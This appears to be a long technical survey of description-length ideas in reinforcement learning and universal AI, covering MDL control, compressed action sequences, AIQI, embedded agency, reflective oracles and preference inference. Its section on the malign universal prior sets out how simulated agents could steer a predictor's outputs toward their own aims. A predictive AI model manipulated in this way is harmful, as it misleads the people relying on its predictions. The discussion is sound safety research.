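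E[R] − λ (L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)),

where E[R] is the expected reward, π₀ the default policy, π the control policy, and λ the price of description length. L(π|π₀) is the relative entropy between the two policies' action probabilities. The method controls L(π₀) by adding random noise to the default network's parameters and favouring high noise. A parameter that still works under heavy noise carries little information.

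The agent learns each new task while staying close to the default policy. It then retrains the default policy on actions from all the tasks so far, with a penalty for complexity. Without this penalty, the default policy could copy the latest task's policy and hinder the agent when the task changes.

One experiment used an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. The agent's input included its position, its last action, its last reward and the location of the goal. For 20,000 episodes, the goal appeared in one of two rooms. For the next 20,000, it appeared in one of the other two, and the agent had 25 steps per episode instead of 100. The default policy learned to ignore the goal, because position and direction of travel predicted the next action better when averaged over all goals. That action was usually to head for the nearest door.

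Over ten runs, the agent adapted faster in the second phase than one whose unpenalised default policy had overfitted to the first two rooms. It did about as well as an agent whose designers had hidden the goal from the default policy by hand. In this case, the penalty produced a restriction that the designers already knew to be useful.

The method did more in some continuous control tasks. In each episode, a simulated walker was randomly assigned to stand, walk or run. The default policy learned to ignore both the assigned task and several velocity measurements. Over eight runs, the agent learned faster than one whose designers had hidden only the task. Hiding the same velocity measurements by hand closed only part of the gap, so the penalty's benefit went beyond selecting inputs.

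The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. It compares the default policies with the best single default in hindsight. After K tasks, the average shortfall is at most

(C + 1) ln(1/ε) / √K,

where C measures the complexity of that best default and ε is the smallest probability that a default gives to the right action. The shortfall can never exceed ln(1/ε) anyway, so the bound is informative only if K is greater than (C + 1)². For C = 10, this requires more than 121 tasks, while the experiments with simulated bodies used three or four per body.

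The dual-process paper uses the same objective to model human habits. In the Stroop task, people see a colour's name in coloured print and must either read the word, which is the more practised response, or name the colour of the print. After training, the model's default policy always read the word, whatever the instruction. The control policy departed most from this default when the instruction was to name the print colour and the word named a different one. People also respond most slowly on these trials. Most of the paper's simulations reproduce such patterns qualitatively instead of fitting measured data. The simulations suggest that a penalty on complex policies can help describe real agents, even though it reduces the reward of an ideal one.

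### Compressing sequences of actions

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, penalised the complexity of action sequences instead of the complexity of policies. Walking, for example, repeats the same movements, so a good walker's actions should be compressible. One of their agents loses reward according to how much its next action adds to the length of its recent actions when compressed with LZ4, a standard compression program from the LZ77 family. A second agent uses a transformer that learns to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones, and loses reward for actions to which the transformer assigns low probability.

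The team compared both with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that adds a reward for acting randomly, and with a version that also learns which individual actions are common. Each agent practised eight simulated control tasks for a million steps in five runs. The LZ4 agent learned faster than both of these algorithms on most tasks and often ended with a higher reward, and at worst it matched soft actor-critic. Reducing soft actor-critic's reward for randomness did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come simply from acting more predictably at each step.

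The transformer agent did best on two tasks but earned only about 75 per cent as much reward as the LZ4 agent on the running, walking and hopping tasks. It often simplified its behaviour by holding one joint at a constant value or switching another between two extremes. It earned the most reward per bit of information in its actions on five of the eight tasks, and the LZ4 agent did so on the other three. A stronger preference for predictable behaviour thus reduced the information in the agent's actions but also lowered its reward.

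Both compressors captured some of the structure of good behaviour. In one test, the trained agent chose the first 15 actions, and the compressor alone generated the rest without further observations. The transformer usually did best, as expected, since it had been trained on successful behaviour. LZ4 had no training but earned nearly as much reward as the transformer on two running tasks.

The evidence that compression makes agents robust is weaker. Saanum and colleagues added random noise to the agents' observations on seven of the tasks. The LZ4 agent earned the most reward at every level of noise, which they attribute partly to its preference for simple sequences. But its reward fell to 28 per cent of the noise-free level, while soft actor-critic's fell to 30 per cent. Most of its advantage under noise may therefore come from having learned a policy that was already better without noise.

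A policy's description length can differ from that of the actions it produces. In the coin game, "guess whatever came up last time" is a short policy, but its guesses are as hard to compress as the coin tosses. A long policy may contain thousands of rules for emergencies and still produce the same few actions in ordinary conditions. A penalty on the description length of the actions taken doesn't count the unused rules, although the policy's value may depend on them.

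The methods also differ in which parts of the agent they penalise for complexity. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) finds reusable skills by shortening the encoding of recorded behaviour, but relies on neural networks' tendency towards simple solutions to limit the size of the model.

| Method | Penalised | Not penalised |
|---|---|---|
| MDL control | Information in the default policy; departures from it | Size of the control policy |
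| Sequence prior with LZ4 | Extra length of the compressed actions | Size of the policy |
| Sequence prior with a transformer | Actions the transformer predicts badly | Size of the policy and of the transformer |
| *Learning Options via Compression* | Encoding of recorded behaviour | Size of the model |

None of these methods measures the program length in the statistical bound, so their success does not test that bound. Saanum and colleagues point out that a powerful enough transformer could learn to predict complicated behaviour, and suggest penalising the transformer's description length too.

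### Universal prediction of returns

An agent can also apply the razor to predictions of its own reward. Kim and Lee's model-free agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), does this with its mixture of return predictors. Q is the usual symbol for the expected return of an action.

The return covers the next H steps, so the agent learns the true value only after a delay. Kim and Lee handle this by keeping N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and using them in rotation.

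1. The agent calculates the discounted reward over H steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and rounds it down to a multiple of 1/M.
2. It inserts these returns into its history at every N-th step. Each mixture uses a different set of steps, so by the time its turn comes, all the returns it needs are known.
3. The mixture whose turn it is gives a distribution over returns for each possible action.
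4. The agent takes the action with the highest expected return, or with probability τ picks an action at random.

Their theorem states that, with probability 1, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best attainable eventually stays within ε, or arbitrarily close to it. The table lists the conditions that the agent's settings must meet for a discount factor γ, with an example for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

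| Setting | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a random action | τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Levels of return | M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | At least 10,000 |
| Horizon | Later rewards have at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the total weight | 917 steps |
| Number of mixtures | N ≥ H + log(ε/5)/log γ | At least 1,307 |

Every mixture must also contain the true distribution of the agent's returns. This is the demanding condition, and the proof meets it with a reflective oracle. The theorem allows any positive weights, as does the dominance argument for Solomonoff's mixture. Shorter predictors therefore don't need more weight, and description length can affect only how quickly the agent learns.

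The proof first shows that the predicted returns become accurate. Once they are, the agent nearly always takes the action that is best given how it will behave afterwards. If no single change of action can improve the result by much, a series of such changes can't either, and discounting makes changes in the distant future unimportant.

This reasoning has to cover actions the agent hardly ever takes, so it depends on random exploration. In the example, the proof considers sequences of up to 391 actions. With two possible actions, it guarantees the result only after the mixtures' error falls below about 10^(−1,682). The agent may perform well long before that, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of when.

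Kim and Lee also built a version that predicts returns with context trees, and compared it with Monte Carlo AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs of each, their agent did better for the same amount of computing time because it didn't have to sample possible futures. But Monte Carlo AIXI sampled only 40 to 200 futures per decision, while Veness and colleagues used 250 to 5,000 for nearly optimal play on these problems. The new agent also had 100,000 steps to learn, compared with 10,000 steps in total for Monte Carlo AIXI. The comparison shows that the new agent has an advantage when computation is limited and experience is plentiful. It doesn't test the theorem, because this version used fewer mixtures than the theorem requires.

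Predicting returns instead of the world also has a drawback when an agent learns by watching someone else. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 if the player presses button A every time, 0 if the player starts with A but later presses another button, and 0.2 if the player starts with any other button. AIQI watches a player who, after starting with A, completes the sequence only one time in ten. This player gets 0.1 on average from starting with A, so AIQI learns to start with another button. It has learned the value of starting with A for someone who usually fails to complete the sequence, although it could get 1 by pressing A every time.

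Kim and Lee use a game of this kind to prove that their agent may fail to learn good behaviour from another agent's actions. Hutter showed in 2002 that AIXI succeeds in this setting whenever any policy can. AIXI learns the rules of the game separately from the player's behaviour, so it can predict the reward a different policy would get. A return predictor combines the two, so its predictions can become wrong when the behaviour changes, even if the world stays the same.

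## Agents that are part of the world they model

Real agents are part of the world they model, whereas AIXI is separate from its environment. A robot's processor obeys the same physics as its surroundings, and someone can unplug, reprogram or copy it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about their own brain. An embedded agent, by contrast, has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than its world, can examine and change itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

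### What AIXI leaves out

A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which would fill the agent's whole memory and leave no room for the rest of the world. AIXI avoids this problem because it is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds. For the same reason, none of those worlds can contain AIXI.

An embedded agent can't work through a full description of the true world, so its learning problem isn't realizable. The bound on a mixture's loss relative to its hypotheses still holds. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions no longer apply, and the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

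Kosoy described another danger in *14*, an episode of Filan's research podcast (Filan, 2022). If none of an agent's hypotheses fits the whole world, the agent may fail to learn even a part that one of them gets right. Suppose the even-numbered digits of a binary sequence are 1 with probability 0.9 and the odd-numbered digits are fair coin flips. Hypothesis A is right about the even-numbered digits but applies the same rule to the odd-numbered ones. Hypothesis B treats every digit as a fair coin flip. For each pair of digits, relative to the true probabilities, A loses about 0.74 bits on the odd-numbered one and B loses 0.53 on the even-numbered one. After 100 pairs, the odds favour B by more than a million to one on average, so the agent treats the even-numbered digits as coin flips, although it started with a hypothesis that predicted them correctly.

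A game that Nate Soares described shows what can happen when an agent affects the world outside its official output channel. Two machines each earn 2 if they cooperate. One of them can also search for a way to exploit its partner, which would earn it 3 and leave the partner with nothing. The search takes so much computation that the machine heats up, and a cautious partner that detects the heat will defect, which leaves both with 1. AIXItl runs its enormous set of candidate policies at every step, so it is always hot, whatever output it chooses, and always earns 1. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, replies that such situations are far-fetched, and that a practical agent could choose its computations in the same way as its other actions. Kosoy's metacognitive agents would choose their computations this way.

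### The anvil argument

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that computes AIXI's choices. AIXI can consider that its percepts will stop, which it counts as a reward of 0 from then on, but it has no particular reason to connect this with damage to a computer. Critics conclude that an approximation of AIXI with a robot body might drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens.

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not harm its own body. For much of history people believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, and they mostly looked after their bodies anyway. One reply is that people also feel pain, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth accepts that an agent may need something similar. Engineers could install sensors that lower the reward when the body is at risk. AIXI would not need to know what its body is, because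 it could learn which events come before a loss of reward before it understood why.

Pain can teach an agent to avoid injuries that it survives. To avoid a first fatal blow, the agent must also generalise from smaller ones, but AIXI lacks the hypothesis that would explain what the blows have in common. Wyeth has proposed a change to AIXI that supplies a substitute for this hypothesis. If engineers tamper with the agent's circuits so that it acts badly for an hour, ordinary AIXI treats the bad actions as if it had chosen them. It carries on from the resulting situation and learns nothing from them about its circuits.

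The modified agent ignores the record of its past actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step. It still observes the effects of its actual actions, for example in images of its own arm. The arm normally moves as the agent chose, but during the tampering it does not, so the agent has to explain the difference with a rule about the world, such as "when someone touches that circuit board, the arm stops moving as chosen". The prediction that a falling anvil would permanently stop the arm from moving as chosen is then a short extension of a rule the agent already believes.

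Wyeth proves that if a computable process corrupts this agent's actions, the agent receives the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary AIXI in a world whose rules include the corruption. But the agent needs to experience harmless tampering before it meets an anvil. The proof also assumes that the agent calculates AIXI's choices perfectly. A real approximation improves with more computing power, so it might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering.

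### One distribution for actions and percepts

A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to treat its actions as part of what the world produces. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, which applies a single Solomonoff mixture to the whole history, so the same programs must predict both actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions the mixture on it and plans ahead as AIXI does.

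When an agent models itself as part of its world, its own actions become evidence about that world. Suppose two programs have equal weight, and one assigns probability 0.9 to the agent pressing left while the other assigns 0.1. If the agent presses left, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the first program before the agent observes any result. AIXI's programs take the actions as given, so the action alone would leave its odds even.

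Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments, in which each percept is just a reward equal to the last action, 0 or 1. AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes, and if the copying rule has a 10-bit program, its total prediction error is at most about 7. But for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes confident of the rule. It repeatedly gives the correct percept a probability clearly below 1, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero.

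The missing probability goes to programs in Solomonoff's mixture that print part of a sequence and then nothing more. On these sequences, such programs repeatedly hold a significant share of the weight. Suppose the mixture gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.01, and no further output 0.39. Normalising the distribution drops the last possibility and rescales the others, which raises the correct percept's probability to about 0.98. With this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the correct percepts in every deterministic computable environment, for any sequence of actions.

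The proof uses a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, and that result also requires normalisation. For environments with random percepts, it is an open problem whether convergence holds even after normalisation, and Wyeth and Hutter think convergence is unlikely.

It is also unclear whether the failure would occur in practice. The proof uses actions chosen to defeat the predictor, whereas joint AIXI chooses actions to earn reward. In the copying environment, always choosing 1 would earn the most reward and produce a computable history, which the mixture learns to predict. Only uncomputable sequences of actions can cause the failure. Joint AIXI may choose such a sequence, but nobody has shown that it would.

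### Agents that meet their equals

If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. Two AIXIs cannot model each other either, because each considers only computable worlds and the other is not computable. Their priors lack what game theorists call a grain of truth. A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the way the other players actually behave.

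Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a general solution in 2015, the reflective oracle. Given a program and a number p, the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program can also query the oracle, which seems to lead to a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so that either fixed answer is wrong.

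A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed. Players who try to outguess each other at rock-paper-scissors end up choosing at random for the same reason.

With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself, and its choices are no harder to compute than those worlds. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which makes reflective AIXI limit-computable. No one has proved that exactly optimal AIXI is limit-computable, and Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they do not know how it would respond to an opportunity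 to improve itself.

Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. One oracle can predict without contradiction that both will keep left, and another that both will keep right. A driver who consults the first will crash into a driver who consults the second. Someone therefore has to coordinate the agents' designs in advance, which is an odd requirement for agents that are supposed to learn about others they have never met.

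### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI assumes that it will plan perfectly at every future step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues defined in 2023, predicts its own behaviour. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over its own policies. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards act as the second mixture predicts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.4 now, and another gives a reward of 1 only if the agent follows it up correctly at the next step. If the agent predicts a 30% chance that it will do so, the second action's expected reward is 0.3, so it takes the first.

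Predicting its own actions saves Self-AIXI from searching through its future choices, but those predictions have to be good. The theory requires that the policies Self-AIXI considers include an optimal one, and reflective oracles are one way to meet this condition. Its mixtures over policies and environments are also independent, so unlike joint AIXI, Self-AIXI learns nothing about the world from its own choices.

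Meulemans and colleagues combine these approaches. Their agents consider hypotheses about the whole universe, each of which describes the agent's policy and its environment together. The universal version uses a Solomonoff prior and reflective oracles. It has a "grain of truth", meaning that it assigns nonzero probability to other agents of its kind. The agents can therefore predict each other consistently, even though each must predict what the others will predict about it.

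Connecting the policy and the environment can change how an agent plays a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players earn 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so defection is the rational choice in classical game theory. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's. If an agent expects the other to make the same choice with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p). The agent cooperates if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself, for which p is 1.

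This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and a player's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Philosophers still disagree about which is right. The 2025 paper adds that the similarity follows from Occam's razor and does not need to be assumed separately. A universe that contains two similar agents, such as two AI systems built from the same base model, has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

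Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A copy of it might add 10 bits to the description of the universe, while an unrelated player of equal complexity adds 1,000, so the universe with the copy gets 2^990 times as much weight. But a player who always defects might also add only 10 bits. The prior therefore gives similar agents more weight than complex unrelated ones, but not more than simple ones, and the agent still has to learn which kind of player it faces.

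Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected to other agents' choices. This result is limited because an agent may never test its beliefs about actions it does not take.

Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show how an agent that reasons about its own actions can fail. If the agent is certain it will take one bill, the probability of taking the other is 0, and conditioning on that action means dividing by 0. A universal mixture avoids this because it gives every finite history a positive probability. But an agent that reasons by proof can still make the wrong choice if its rule is to take the $5 when it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise to take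 the $10.

1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".
2. If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. So would the second half, since in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, P then has a proof.

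Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It never learns that its belief about the $10 bill is wrong, because that belief keeps it from taking the bill. The threat in a dogmatic prior goes uncorrected in the same way.

### An agent made of cells

Reflective oracles require unlimited computing power. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with a world that computes the agent. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. A grid that follows this rule can run any program, so a finite patch of it can be an agent. The surrounding cells provide the agent's inputs.

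If everything that affects the patch reaches it through these inputs, the patch and the rest of the grid behave like an ordinary agent and an environment it only partly observes. AIXI's division between agent and environment can therefore accurately describe an agent inside its world. But the division does not protect the agent, because a moving pattern that wrecks the patch also arrives as input through the surrounding cells.

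The agent is always limited, because a patch of 1,000 cells has at most 2^1,000 internal states and the grid has infinitely many. Adding cells helps, but the agent can never outgrow its world. Lewandowski and colleagues use description length to measure how well it uses its limited capacity. They define interactivity as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past. An agent that repeats one action has low interactivity because its future is simple. One that acts on coin flips also has low interactivity, because its past does not help to describe its future. If the future takes 400 bits to describe alone and 50 bits given the past, the interactivity is 350 bits.

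The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. Since the description length K is uncomputable, a practical version uses prediction errors instead, comparing those of a predictor that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped. An agent that maximises the difference between these errors does worse if it stops learning. In an experiment where agents saw only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained interactivity, and adding layers raised it considerably, but deep networks with a standard nonlinear design could not sustain it.

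This gives an embedded agent a reason to keep learning only if its goal is interactivity. An agent that earns full reward by repeating one action does not need interactivity. The paper suggests that high interactivity indicates that an agent can learn other behaviour too, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

### The cost of locating an agent

A hypothesis about the whole grid can also have a very different length from a hypothesis about what one patch receives. AIXI's hypotheses describe its own percepts. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this Cartesian privilege, because the agent reasons as if it had a special place in the universe. To predict its percepts from physics, the agent needs the laws of physics plus a bridge rule, which specifies where it is in the universe and how the state of the universe determines its percepts, such as the pixels of its camera.

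Suppose theory A takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs a 500-bit bridge rule, while theory B takes 1,020 bits but needs a bridge rule of only 450. A physicist who compares only the theories prefers A by 20 bits. AIXI compares the totals, 1,500 and 1,470, and prefers B by 30 bits, or odds of about a billion to one. Occam's razor supports both choices because the physicist and AIXI are comparing the lengths of different descriptions.

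In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gave the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would give this practically no weight, because the laws would have to single out one camera, which might take another 500 bits (the numbers here are invented). But AIXI's hypothesis already contains the bridge rule, which singles out the camera, so the exception might add only 20 bits. AIXI would then give it about a millionth of the weight it gives unchanged physics.

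Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that a longer hypothesis can hurt an agent far more than a predictor. The extra bits may hardly matter to a predictor because, by the error bound for Solomonoff's mixture, 500 extra bits allow at most 500 extra wrong guesses, which a camera that records millions of pixels per second could make up for quickly. In the password game, however, each extra bit doubles the time an agent takes to learn. A practical learner also has more hypotheses to test when the right one is longer.

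An alternative is to describe the universe from no one's point of view. The agent knows its own source code and works out where a hypothetical universe would run that code, and with what inputs. It should expect to observe those inputs if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis then needs no separate bridge rule, and a towel on a camera is treated like any other part of the universe. The agent can also consider how it came to exist, which AIXI cannot do because its hypotheses begin with its first percept.

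The theory relies on infra-Bayesianism because with ordinary probabilities every program would count as running in every universe. An odd consequence of the theory is that the agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst outcome, and no life can be worse than nonexistence, which many people dispute. Kosoy regards this consequence as the strongest objection to the theory and says that every solution she knows of requires accepting something strange.

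### Whether the universal prior is malign

Bridge rules also play a part in Christiano's 2016 argument that the universal prior is malign, meaning that some of its short programs may try to manipulate whoever uses it.

1. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so it gives weight to short programs that simulate entire universes.
2. Intelligent life may evolve in some of these universes and realise that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions.
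3. Its members could arrange for part of their universe to output the data that such a predictor has seen so far, followed by predictions that serve their own aims.
4. The program for their universe then fits all the data, so the predictor gives it some weight.

The weight of the manipulators' program depends on the bridge rules. In the invented example, true physics took 1,000 bits and its bridge rule took 500, for a total of 1,500. Suppose the other universe also takes 1,000 bits, but its inhabitants write their output somewhere that takes only 50 bits to specify, and picking out this predictor from those they want to influence takes another 200. Their program then totals 1,250 bits and starts with 2^250 times the weight of the true one. Christiano has said there is a significant probability that the real ratio is 2^100 or more.

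The error bound still holds. If the true program is 1,500 bits long, a predictor that always guesses the more probable bit makes at most 1,500 wrong guesses, however many manipulators there are. But the manipulators can choose when those wrong guesses happen, and one false prediction about whether a new reactor is safe could do more harm than a thousand about the weather.

Wyeth finds the argument weak. Nobody has proved that such programs would have much weight, and he sees the argument as a version of the idea that the predictor lives in a simulation. Different manipulators would want different false predictions, which makes it hard to anticipate any particular one. Each time the data continue normally, the programs that predicted a departure at that point are ruled out, so a departure at the next step becomes less likely.

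One reply to Wyeth is that the manipulators could run a vast number of simulations and restart them from the latest true data whenever an intervention fails, so their combined weight might not fall with time. This assumes that many civilisations would want to use their resources this way. Kosoy once argued that if the laws of physics had a shorter description inside such a simulation, people probably lived in one and had bigger problems than AI, but she later withdrew that argument.

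Penalizing computation would only partly solve the problem. Simulating a universe takes a long time, but a speed prior adds only one bit for each doubling of running time, and the true physics is slow too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the true program runs for 2^400 steps and the manipulators' program for 2^450. Their totals become 1,900 and 1,700 bits, so the manipulators keep most of their advantage. A rough model of the world with 1,600 bits and 2^40 steps would beat both, at 1,640 bits, but only until its errors added another 60 bits. The penalty would thus protect the agent for a while by making it doubt that it lives in a large universe.

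Kosoy has suggested penalizing computation only in the bridge rule. The physics would be drawn from a simplicity prior, and a random finite automaton with many states would translate it into observations. Bridge rules could then be long if they were easy to compute, and the manipulators would gain nothing from a shorter one.

Christiano had considered a similar idea and worried about a universe that runs every possible program, with the bridge rule picking out the useful one. Kosoy replied that a random automaton would hardly ever do this. For a 100-bit program and an automaton with 1,000 states, she estimates a probability of about 10^(−300), compared with 10^(−30) for drawing the program directly from the simplicity prior. Christiano remained concerned that manipulators would exploit any other flaw in the prior. Kosoy expects most flaws to do little harm, because manipulators from a universe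 favoured by the flawed prior would tend to target universes that the same prior favours.

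## Describing other agents by their shortest explanation

An observer may want to know what an agent wants, for example to help it. In the coin game, a player who always guesses one may want money and know that the coins are fair. But a player who wants to lose money, and is as bad as possible at losing it, would make the same guesses. Watching the two players with other coins or in other games would not distinguish them, because the second player's mistake always cancels the unusual goal.

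### A planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's biases. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and can learn nothing more by watching. The observer must then infer the planner and reward function that produced the policy.

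A person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. This is a problem for an assistant acting on the person's behalf. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that if any reward function is possible, then for every policy the assistant might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

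Occam's razor normally helps when many hypotheses fit the data. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it fails here because three empty explanations are also very short:

1. The planner ignores rewards and always returns the observed policy, and the reward is always 0.
2. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else.
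3. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else.

In the first explanation, nothing matters to the person. In the second, the person never makes a mistake, and in the third, the person always does the worst possible thing. A short program can turn any correct explanation into one of these by computing the policy and adding a few instructions, so these empty explanations are never much longer than the shortest correct one.

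Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy takes 1,000 bits, and an explanation most people would accept, which separates what the person wants from the mistakes they make, takes 1,200 bits. With these invented figures, the totals might be as follows.

| Explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards | 1,010 |
| Maximises a reward for doing exactly what the person does | 1,020 |
| Minimises the negative of that reward | 1,025 |
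| Accepted planner and reward | 1,200 |
| Accepted planner and reward, both negated | 1,205 |

A simplicity prior gives the first explanation 2^190 times as much weight as the accepted one. More data cannot change this ratio, because all five explanations predict the same actions in every situation. Penalising running time would not help much either, since an empty explanation can run the accepted planner internally.

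The explanation in the last row reverses everything the person wants and adds a planner that reverses it back. In this example, the accepted explanation is 5 bits shorter than its negation, so the odds are only 32 to 1 against an assistant that would do the person as much harm as possible. Even this advantage depends on the language. If minimising were the basic operation and maximising required an extra instruction, the negated version could be shorter.

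The argument against the accepted explanation depends on the extra 200 bits. If the accepted explanation were the shortest program for the policy, the empty ones would be slightly longer, and the prior would favour the accepted one. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the empty explanations are short, but only conjecture that any reasonable one is much longer. One of their reasons is that human biases are irregular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full explanation has to specify how much of each price was a mistake.

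Another argument is that the policy does not determine which behaviour reflects preferences and which reflects mistakes. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that separates preferences from mistakes must therefore contain information that is not in the policy. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how many bits are involved.

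### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational. A common one is that people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, as in Ortega's model of choice with a penalty for using information. This assumption works if mistakes are random, but if someone makes the same mistake every day, an observer who relies on it will conclude that the person wants the result.

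An observer might instead assume that people's calm statements about what they regret are usually right. This assumption takes few bits to state, and Mindermann and Armstrong themselves expect that simple assumptions could be enough. But the data do not favour it over its opposite. It also needs more detail, because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Mindermann and Armstrong note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share assumptions of this kind.

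Another proposal treats biases as the result of making the best use of limited computing power. The planner would then have a short description, such as "do as well as possible with this much computation". Mindermann and Armstrong reply that such a planner would at best be rational in the environment where humans evolved, and that the proposal confuses human goals with evolution's. The proposal also seems extremely difficult to carry out.

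This problem matters when an observer wants to improve on what the person does. An observer can predict the person without solving it, since all the explanations make the same predictions.

### How much of a policy serves a goal

Kosoy disagrees that behaviour reveals so little. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, which scores how well a simple goal accounts for a complex policy. The score of a policy π is the highest value, over all choices of U and M, of

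min K(π′) − K(U, M).

U is a computable utility function over histories, and M is a reference machine that determines a Solomonoff prior. The minimum covers all policies π′ whose expected utility under that prior is at least as high as that of π. A high score means U and M are simple, but no simple policy does as well as π.

Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to specify and earns a lot of money, and the prior takes 50 bits. The table compares four interpretations, again with invented figures.

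| Supposed goal | Goal and prior, bits | Shortest policy that does as well, bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 100 | 700 | 600 |
| Doing exactly what the policy does | 1,050 | 1,000 | −50 |
| No preference | 55 | 10 | −45 |
| Losing money | 105 | 10 | −95 |

The second goal fits the policy perfectly, but describing it takes as many bits as describing the policy. If the agent has no preference, any policy does equally well, including a very short one. If the goal is to lose money, the policy does so badly that almost any short policy does at least as well. Earning money has the highest difference, 600, so by this measure it is the agent's goal.

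Kosoy's measure avoids the empty explanations because it doesn't allow an arbitrary planner. It uses only how well the policy maximises each utility function, so by definition no agent can be perfectly bad at getting what it wants. This is a normative assumption, though much weaker than perfect rationality. Systematic mistakes also remain a problem. If adding "prefers to start work late" to the goal takes 20 bits and lengthens the shortest equally good policy by 30 bits, procrastination counts as a preference under the measure.

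AIXI's score is infinite, but a computable policy's score cannot be much higher than the policy's complexity. Kosoy therefore reads the score roughly as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A policy that plays back a long list of random actions is complex, but she expects it to score low because a short policy would probably serve any simple goal equally well. Changing the machine used to measure complexity shifts the score by at most a constant, whereas the Legg-Hutter measure has no such guarantee.

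The measure currently ignores running time. A short program can play perfect chess given enough time, so a grandmaster's skill might add almost nothing to the score. Kosoy acknowledges that the measure shares AIXI's problems, and suggests replacing K with the complexity measure of a frugal universal prior.

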